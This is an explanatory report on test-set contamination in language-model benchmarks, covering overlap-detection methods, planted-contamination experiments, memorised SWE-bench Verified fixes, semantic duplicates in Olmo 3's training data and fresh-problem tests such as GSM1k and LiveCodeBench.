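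The estimated gains from contamination were much larger than developers had reported. For Llama 1 65B, they were 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 18 points on the programming test HumanEval, and at least 10 points each on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the largest Pythia model, they were roughly 2 to 8 points. Under the longest-match rule, 54 pairs of model and benchmark showed a significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 under each of the other rules.

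The settings earlier researchers used for contamination checks missed many of the questions on which models did unusually well. On PIQA, one rule found overlap in 68% of the questions when it matched *n*-grams with *n* = 8, but in only 34% with *n* = 10. Ignoring text that occurred just once in the corpus also made the gain from contamination look smaller. Larger models often gained more from the same questions, except on benchmarks where they already scored highly without contamination.

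Choosing a threshold because it gives a large effect tends to exaggerate that effect, much as picking the best of twenty models exaggerates its accuracy. If 100 independent comparisons involve no real effect, the largest *z* among them will typically be about 2.5. The thresholds here mostly divide the same questions in the same way, so they are not independent, and the largest *z* from luck should be somewhat smaller. With longest match, the average *z* was 12.1 on Big Bench Hard and 7.3 on MMLU, far too high to be luck. On HumanEval it was only 2.6, so the 18-point effect there is much less certain.

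Searching for a large effect can also mislead even when *z* is high, because a rule that happens to flag easy questions will produce a large gain whether or not the model trained on them. Big Bench Hard combines tasks of different difficulty, and if the wording of its easier tasks is common on the web, the model will score higher on the flagged questions for that reason alone. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for rules that are already plausible measures of contamination. They add that it cannot show contamination to be harmless, because it treats any match without an effect as a false alarm.

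An example from Singh and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge whether contamination helped in a single case. In a school mathematics problem, someone assembles 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles, and the task is to work out how many wheels are left over. The closest text in the corpus mentioned 84 cars and 73 motorcycles, and may come from another version of the same problem. Only the two larger of the four Llama models solved the wheel problem. Singh and colleagues think contamination probably helped, but larger models also solve more problems of this kind without contamination.

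The 25-point estimate is therefore strong evidence that the flagged questions differ from the clean ones, but much weaker evidence of how far Llama's score would have fallen if Meta had removed the flagged questions from the corpus. Measuring that requires training models with and without those questions.

### Planting test questions in the training data

Jiang and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on 3.3 billion tokens. They added the test questions to some of the training corpora, alone or with the answers. Each result is the average of three training runs.

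| Test | Nothing planted | Questions only | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (judging sentiment), accuracy | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension), F1 score | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |

The answers helped most on SQuAD, where the model has to write its answer. On MMLU, which has four options per question, all three versions did slightly worse than guessing, so the results could show little about the effect of contamination. Repeating the planted items raised scores on these three tests at first, but scores began to fall at around 10 copies. At 20 copies, some were lower than with no contamination. Jiang and colleagues warn that this pattern may not hold for other datasets.

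They then applied Llama 2's procedure to a model that had trained on every SQuAD question with its answer. The model scored 9.9 on the "clean" questions and 10.2 on the "dirty" ones, although its score on all the questions was about 11.3. Someone comparing only the clean and dirty groups would have concluded that contamination hardly mattered.

This is a less direct failure of the procedure than it seems. The overlap figures are the same for the contaminated and uncontaminated models, so the researchers apparently calculated them without the planted copies. Searching the contaminated corpus would have flagged every question, but that would have left no clean questions to compare, so the method fails either way when a whole benchmark leaks.

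Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, deliberately added a test that requires longer answers to the training data. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on corpora with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With up to about 10 copies, the models solved hardly any more problems than without contamination. With around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly the maximum.

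The models had learned to recite the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to about zero at every level of contamination. These models may have been too small to learn anything more general from the solutions, so the result may not hold for larger models.

The contamination was also very heavy by the standards of a real corpus. One copy of the test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. The same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be more than 200,000 copies. Larger models may need fewer copies to show the same effect, but training on fresh text weakens it. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models for longer on fresh text, the contaminated models' loss on the test set rose. For models with 93 million parameters, this happened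 even with a single copy.

Almost every model trained on one copy of the MATH test set had a loss on it below 3.59 nats, the researchers' estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach with an uncontaminated corpus. That estimate is an extrapolation, but the result shows that a single leaked copy can lower test loss while barely changing the number of correct answers.

The effect of contamination on scores also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model always writes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it writes less probable ones more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Over a long solution, even a small chance of departing from the memorised text at each token adds up. A model with a 99% chance of writing each token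 correctly will recite 100 tokens without error 37% of the time, and 400 tokens only 2% of the time. This matters less on multiple-choice tests, where the model needs to write only one correct letter.

Further training on similar problems can weaken the effect of a leak. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, test loss fell for models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set and rose for those that had trained on more. The heavily contaminated models got better at unfamiliar problems, but this helped them less than forgetting the memorised solutions hurt them.

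Test questions can have a larger effect if they enter during fine-tuning, where the training set is small. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. The same model averaged 42.5% when fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples instead, and 61.2% when fine-tuned on 1.2 million, though the largest set did not give the best score on every benchmark.

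Google has tested the effect of leaked benchmark questions on larger models. According to Singh and colleagues, training on web pages with extracts from HellaSwag raised Gemini Pro's score by 4.9 points and the larger Gemini Ultra's by 8.2. Training on reformatted HumanEval problems raised Gemini 1.5's score by 14.6 points. These results show that capable models can exploit leaked questions, but not how much they gain when the questions are scattered through an ordinary pretraining corpus.

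### Checks that need no access to the corpus

Outside researchers usually cannot search a commercial model's corpus, so they look for traces of the test in the model's behaviour. Singh and colleagues describe several methods:

- Give the model the beginning of a test question and check whether it can complete it.
- Show it the original question among reworded versions and ask it to pick out the original.
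- Measure the probabilities it gives to the least likely words in the question.
- Compare the probability it gives to the questions in their published order with the probability it gives to them in random orders.

The order test has the clearest statistical basis. If the published order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file has a 1 in 100 chance of assigning that order a higher probability than all of 99 random ones. But the test can miss a leak in which the questions appeared separately or in another order, as they might on a discussion forum.

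The other methods are forms of extraction or membership inference and have the same weaknesses. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that such methods are ineffective at detecting contamination, so they studied only models whose training corpora they could search.

A list of known cases is also hard to interpret. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) collected 566 reports, including 24 contaminated test sets for GPT-3 and eight for PaLM, counting any overlap as contamination. GPT-3 has more entries largely because its developers checked and published results for more benchmarks, so the difference does not show that PaLM's corpus was cleaner.

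Another way to estimate inflation is to compare a model's answers to the original questions with its answers to paraphrases. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) did this for 47 public models on four benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. The researchers first tried the method on 74 models they knew to be contaminated or uncontaminated, to find out how small a leak it could detect. They conclude that contamination raised the public models' scores by similar amounts, so it rarely changed their ranking.

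That reassures someone who only wants to choose the better of two models, but not someone who wants to know whether a model really solves 90% of such problems. The method can also underestimate inflation if a model trained on paraphrases as well as the originals, because its scores on both versions will be too high.

### Current practice and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Developers of smaller models still publish n-gram checks. *HRM-Text* (2026) used Llama 2's four groups to check a model with a billion parameters and found a significant effect only on DROP, with matches of 13 tokens but not 20. The shorter matches may have been false alarms, or the longer ones may have missed real contamination, and the comparison alone cannot show which. *IronLLM* (2026) gives more weight to 5-grams that are rare in the data, which reduces the influence of stock phrases. Its developers also searched the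 fine-tuning data for examples similar in meaning to the test questions.

For the leading models, attention has moved from short questions to programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The human programmers' own fixes are also public, so they can easily end up in a training corpus.

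*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had released in 2024. In the six months before the announcement, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark, OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that o3, one of its earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

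At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct fixes because they differed from the original in some detail. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out. About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score about 84%.

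Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix can satisfy requirements it was never given. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

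To search for contamination more widely, OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini produced the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

This is convincing evidence of memorisation, but OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model had memorised or how far its score would fall without them. The questioning model was given the original fix and could have revealed parts of the answer. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases and reviewed the published examples by hand.

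Some of the knowledge is useful outside the benchmark, because the fixes are part of the current versions of popular software, which a programmer would want an assistant to know well. But a score that depends on remembering a fix is a poor guide to how the model would repair a fault that nobody has fixed. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

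In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview still reported SWE-bench Verified, but it included a section on contamination in that benchmark and two tests that use images. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic accepted that some leakage was inevitable despite its filters. It used a Claude model to compare each fix that Mythos Preview wrote with the original and estimate the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised the original. Copied comments counted as evidence of memorisation, but code that any competent programmer would have written did not.

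Checking the model's answers this way avoids having to match questions against a huge corpus, but it can also make errors. A short fix may have only one natural form, so a model can match the original without having memorised it. The check could also miss memorisation if a model has memorised one crucial detail, such as the name of a parameter, and writes the rest differently.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, no longer has a separate section on contamination or lists SWE-bench Verified among its main coding tests. It lists SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. That may not hold for newer models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, four months after OpenAI's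 recommendation, so their training data could include public discussion of the benchmark's problems.

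## Test questions whose equivalents are in the training data

A corpus stripped of every copy of a benchmark's questions would still contain many exercises that teach how to answer them. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 for such exercises, then fine-tuned models on exercises of this kind to measure how much they raise scores.

### The same problem in other words

The researchers count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question, even if the wording differs. One MBPP problem asks for the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its match in Olmo 3's data asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If you replace each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1, the first problem becomes the second. The string 1100010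 becomes −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, and the largest sum is 3.

A training item also counts as a duplicate if it is more general than the test question, but not if it solves only part of the question. The table shows how a language model classified 2,350 of the duplicates. CodeForces is a set of problems from programming competitions.

| Relation of the training item to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
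|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The last row is the largest and the most debatable as a form of contamination. A programmer who recognises a puzzle about 0s and 1s as a familiar problem about sums is using a skill that programming competitions are meant to test.

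### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The researchers took a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. A language model converted each passage and each test problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the texts are. For each problem, the researchers took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of passages in each of five datasets. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify the candidates as duplicates or not, and Gemini 3 Pro to recheck those classified as duplicates.

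Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate. Many of these are probably not leaks, because MBPP includes tasks such as computing the volume of a sphere or finding the even numbers in a list, and programmers often write such functions without having seen the benchmark.

The researchers call their figures lower bounds, because they searched little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. They tested the judge on 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the plain restatements, but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was more general than the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any type of non-duplicate.

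False positives, on the other hand, could have inflated the CodeForces figure. Taking a hundred candidates per problem from each of five datasets gives 234,000 pairs, and the researchers confirmed 1,150 of them as duplicates. A false-positive rate of half a percent could produce that many, and 190 hand-labelled pairs are too few to rule out such a rate. But the second judge should have removed many errors, and the share of candidates judged to be duplicates rises steeply with similarity, as expected if most are real. The MBPP result is more secure, because the search found a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP problems among the closest matches alone, compared with 28% for CodeForces.

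The usual filters, which detect copied wording, removed few of the duplicates. GPT-3's filter, which flags any shared run of 13 words, removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. The pipeline Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%, respectively. Five methods combined removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates, and seven combined removed 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

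Some developers now screen training data for test questions with the same meaning, as well as the same wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about five million pairs. A pretraining corpus has billions of documents and would require far more comparisons. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest using a small model as a filter, and the two they trained caught 84% of CodeForces duplicates and 89% of MBPP duplicates in a validation set. But a filter that removed every duplicate of MBPP would also remove many of the ordinary exercises from which a model learns to program.

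### Training on half a benchmark

The researchers next trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark. They tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field. Shallow generalisation would raise scores on the unseen half but not on the control.

Besides MBPP, the researchers used MuSR's murder mysteries, long stories where the model must pick the murderer from two suspects, and ZebraLogic's logic-grid puzzles. To make semantic duplicates, they generated new stories from the same plan of clues, reworded or rearranged the puzzles, and wrote alternative Python solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied step-by-step reasoning for the model to imitate. The table gives accuracy in percent.

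| Benchmark (control) | Trained on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (True Detective) | Nothing extra | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Nothing extra | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
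| MBPP (HumanEval) | Nothing extra | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

(The researchers tried several kinds of semantic duplicate for the first two benchmarks. The table gives the kind that differed most from the originals for MuSR and the kind that worked best on the seen half for ZebraLogic.)

MuSR fits the description of shallow generalisation best. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves but hardly changed on the control, a set of hard detective stories called True Detective. However, random guessing on True Detective would score about 24%, and Olmo began at 28%. A model could get better at mysteries in general and still fail nearly all of these, so the lack of improvement there is weak evidence that the learning was narrow.

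Part of the gain also came from imitating a stronger model. Opus scores 91.6% on these mysteries, and Olmo reached 86–87% in a shorter training run by learning from Opus's reasoning. Olmo reached only 81–83% when its teacher was GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84%.

On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy to about 28% on both halves. Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, including some in the supposedly unseen half. The Olmo team has since corrected this. The copies were in the data for the last training stage, in which Olmo's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. The score had risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where the researchers found no copies, so most of the improvement had another cause.

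The MBPP results count against the claim of shallow generalisation. HumanEval is the control most like its target, MBPP, since both consist of short Python problems, and Olmo could already solve over half of HumanEval. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the score on either half of MBPP. An earlier draft, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), guesses that the duplicates were varied enough to demand some generalisation. This is plausible, because the researchers had asked Opus for several different solutions to each problem, with a comment explaining every line, which is much like a short programming course. But the rise on HumanEval is only about twice its standard error, and the 7.2-point rise on the unseen half of MBPP is about one and a half times its standard error, so neither is certain.

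Shallow generalisation therefore appears clearly on only one of the three benchmarks, the one with the least informative control.

### A run at the estimated natural rate

In those experiments the model trained almost entirely on duplicates. To imitate a more realistic mixture, the researchers estimated how common duplicates are. About 40% of the MBPP candidates from the most similar 0.1% of passages were duplicates, which implies about 4 duplicates of each test problem per 10,000 training items (0.4 × 0.001).

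They applied this rate to MuSR because they had found no natural duplicates of it in the data they searched, so they could control how many the models saw. The clean training set had 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's later training stages. For the contaminated set, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. A third set had 500 exact copies instead. They then trained three models, which had previously only been pretrained, on each set for ten epochs. The table shows the models' accuracy on the other 125 mysteries.

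| Model | Before | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen mysteries by 9.9 to 11.4 points over the clean run. Exact duplicates raised it about as much for the Qwen models, which memorised the old mysteries but also learned something they could apply to new ones. By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues found that much smaller models trained on copies of a mathematics test learned only to reproduce the solutions.

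The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. After five epochs, the contaminated model scored 56.5% and the clean one 57.4%. Over the next five epochs, the contaminated model gained 5.9 points and the clean one lost 6.4, so about half the final gap came from the clean model getting worse. The Qwen results don't have this problem, because their clean runs kept improving. Each condition had only one training run, and the reported significance tests cover variation between questions but not between runs.

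The estimate of the natural rate is also doubtful. If each of the 257 problems in MBPP's test set had duplicates at a rate of 4 in 10,000, and no duplicate matched more than one problem, a tenth of Olmo 3's training items would be duplicates of MBPP problems. Even with a lot of overlap, the share would be implausibly high for a corpus made up mostly of web pages. The rate is for elementary programming exercises, which are unusually common. The search confirmed only two or three duplicates per CodeForces problem and none for MuSR. So the experiment is good evidence that a 5% share of murder mysteries in fine-tuning data can raise scores on other murder mysteries, but weak evidence of how much natural duplicates have raised scores on typical benchmarks.

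### Learning the form of a test

None of the training sets contained a duplicate of any unseen mystery, so anything the models learned about those mysteries from the added items came from other mysteries of the same design. On the seen mysteries, the gains over the clean run were 16.9, 13.2 and 15.3 points. If training on other mysteries accounts for the 9.9 to 11.4 points gained on the unseen half, a duplicate of the question itself added only about 3 to 6 more.

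Most of the effect is therefore "training on the test task", a term from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024). The term covers any use of knowledge about a test's tasks in training, even if no test question leaks. Examples include adding question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data and choosing data by their effect on benchmark scores.

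They compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. Around that time, developers had begun to report such practices. They fitted the formula

accuracy = *r* + α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*,

where *r* is the score from guessing, *C* the computing power used in pretraining and *c* the point at which models start to beat guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

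The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, around 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ fell to nearly zero on both tests. Fine-tuning only the older models produced an advantage similar to the one the newer models had before.

The newer models had no significant advantage on the usual version of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In that version, the model never sees a list of options, and researchers take the answer to which it gives the highest probability. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large advantage. When they put MMLU into the first format, the newer models' advantage on it disappeared. Leaked questions or greater knowledge should have helped in both formats, so the newer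 models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the form of a test. If newer models had learned more mathematics in pretraining, the extra training could have closed the gap by teaching the older ones mathematics.

Something similar may have happened with MuSR. All three models started near 50%, the score from guessing between two suspects. The Qwen models gained about 8 points from the clean data, which contained no mysteries, so they were probably learning to work through a question and state an answer. The further gain from the duplicates could come from learning how these stories present means, motive and opportunity, or from better reasoning about evidence. A control test of moderate difficulty could help distinguish these two explanations.

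If preparation for particular tests distorts scores, giving every model the same preparation should make different benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks by fine-tuning each model on a benchmark's own training questions before the test. This raised the average Kendall's τ, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then ranked 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' scores.

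These results suggest that ordinary scores reflect both general ability and preparation for the particular test. But the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the method measures how well a model could perform after further training, which may differ from the performance its users get.

### Bringing every task into the training data

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, but the organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal. Similarly, the researchers want evaluators to give every model the same training on the test task.

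That would make comparisons fairer, but it leaves open what we can infer about a model's ability from a high score. One view is that learning from similar exercises is ordinary learning. Students practise on old exam papers, and programmers aren't considered cheats for knowing a standard algorithm. If people mostly want help with common tasks, developers serve them well by training models on examples of those tasks, and a benchmark of common tasks measures the ability users need.

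On the opposing view, such a score no longer measures what its readers think it does. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in a taxonomy also titled *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish leaked questions, which inflate a score, from heavy practice on a familiar pattern, which "changes what the score measures". Spiesberger and colleagues add that even a model that interpolates perfectly between its training examples may not be equivalent in practice to one that can handle new kinds of problems.

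Leech points out in *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data* that scores may be rising because models are generalising further, or because growing corpora contain examples similar to more of the tasks. Both explanations predict the same scores on familiar tasks, and it is hard to write an unfamiliar test. According to Leech, at least 3 of the 15 questions in the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had close variants online when students sat it.

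Both sides can be right about the same model. Suppose 90% of a user's tasks resemble the training data, and the model succeeds at 90% of those but only 40% of the rest. The model would score 90% on a benchmark of familiar tasks. That is close enough to its overall success rate of 85% for someone choosing an office assistant, but badly misleading for someone who needs help with unfamiliar tasks.

The benefit of trying to cover every task in training depends on how much training on one task helps with others. If generalisation is usually shallow, developers need examples of every kind of task, and models will keep failing at kinds nobody thought to include. If the rise on HumanEval is more typical, covering many tasks also helps with some that were left out. Results from three benchmarks and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters are too little evidence to tell which is the case.

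Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each benchmark alongside a related control on which the model scores well above chance. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of changes in advance, such as new names, new numbers and irrelevant clauses, and reporting scores with and without them. Comparing those scores would expose a model that depends on familiar wording, but it would probably not detect gains like those on MuSR, where the models improved on stories with different characters and clues. For the same reason, newly written questions are a weaker safeguard if they follow a familiar design.

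Statistical corrections do not yet solve the problem either. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) reports that its estimates of the uncontaminated score were much more accurate than the raw scores, but it tested them only on exact duplicates.

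## How models do on problems newer than their training data

The direct way to check whether a benchmark score is inflated is to test the model on new questions of the same kind. Work on image classifiers showed that such questions are hard to produce.

### Building the same test twice

By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, for almost ten years, so some of the apparent progress might have come from repeatedly choosing models by their scores on one test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original procedures to make new test sets (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid online workers to select those showing a given object. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage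 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

They split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is how much repeated use of the old test has inflated scores on it. The distribution gap appears if the new images are harder on average, despite the researchers' care. Sampling error comes from chance in which images were picked, and with 10,000 new ImageNet photographs it is only about one percentage point either way.

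Comparing many models helps to tell the first two explanations apart. Later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones, whereas they should have gained much less if repeated use had inflated the scores. On CIFAR-10, the new score was about 1.69 × the old score − 72.7, so an improvement from 85% to 95% on the old images corresponded to one from about 71% to 88% on the new ones. The ranking of the models barely changed.

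Harder images would produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which the chance of a correct answer follows a cumulative normal curve in the classifier's skill minus the image's difficulty. The accuracy of one of the weakest CIFAR-10 classifiers fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, and that of the best fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Both drops are about 0.45 standard deviations on the normal curve, as expected if the new images were harder by the same amount for every classifier.

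The researchers also made three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in the share of workers who had picked each photograph as showing the object.

| Photographs used | Average share of workers who picked them | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

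All three versions of the test had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. A lower score on a rebuilt test is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless the new test is known to be equally hard. The experiment also can't rule out that repeated use of the original test inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

### New arithmetic problems

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, rebuilt GSM8K in a similar way. They had people write 2,108 new problems without help from language models. They kept 1,205 after checking the answers and matching the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, and called the result GSM1k.

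"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checks more thoroughly than most studies that its new problems are no harder than the old ones in GSM8K. Annotators asked to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two early models that had probably not trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

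Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, and the largest drop was 8 points. For a model with 75% accuracy, chance alone typically shifts the difference between its scores on two tests of this size by nearly two points, so a small drop for one model could easily be due to chance. But the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed almost no drop on the same questions, so an unlucky draw of hard problems can't explain the larger drops.

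The leading developers might have filtered their training data better, or their models might have learned enough arithmetic for leaked questions to make no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Models that overfit had still learned more than memorised answers. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

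Scores generally dropped more for models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability, which suggests that some had memorised part of the test. The relationship was moderate and accounted for about a third of the variation in the models' ranks.

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, so it is a poor choice for testing newer models. Testing a commercial model on private questions also requires sending them to the company's servers. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, add that outsiders cannot check results on private tests and that some companies may get access when others do not. Private tests are also expensive. One of them, Humanity's Last Exam, needed a $500,000 prize fund to attract questions. Keeping a test private also does not prevent a training corpus from containing semantic duplicates of its questions.

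### Changing the numbers or the wording

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Zhang and colleagues describe one method, which turns each question into a small program that fills in new numbers every time. A model that has memorised only the original answer will then fail, but memorising the steps is still enough to succeed. The questions also cover only a tiny part of the subject.

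*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) compared three kinds of replacement for a benchmark: the same questions reworded, new questions written to resemble the old ones, and a different benchmark for the same skill. It used other models' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. For example, if other models that score 60% on the replacement usually score 37% on the original, a model that scores 60% on the replacement but 72% on the original has an estimated inflation of 35 points.

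They tested the method on models they had fine-tuned on half of a benchmark, using the other half to measure the true inflation. With new questions, the method detected 98% of the contaminated models and estimated the inflation closely. They then applied it to 20 well-known models of the time. None did unusually badly on reworded questions, but new questions revealed four cases of inflation.

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Estimated inflation |
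|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC-Challenge | 69.0% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 points |

Rewording alone would have missed all four. But comparison with a different benchmark can overestimate inflation. It put Phi-2's inflation on GSM8K at 36 points, probably because GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while MathQA, the other benchmark, requires an immediate answer.

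If every reference model's score is inflated by 5 points, a model with the same inflation will appear to have none. The new questions may also be easier for GPT-4 Turbo than for other models, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them.

### Problems published after the cutoff

A problem's date can show that a model did not train on it. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, on programming and mathematics problems from Codeforces and Project Euler. Among problems published before that date, the models did better on those that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub. There was no significant relationship between GitHub appearances and success among later problems. If popular problems were simply easier, popularity should have predicted success in both periods, although the later sample was small and may have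 hidden a relationship.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) regularly adds new problems from programming contests and records their dates. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters did much worse on problems published after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on those published after its training cutoff. Most of the decline was on problems from one site, LeetCode.

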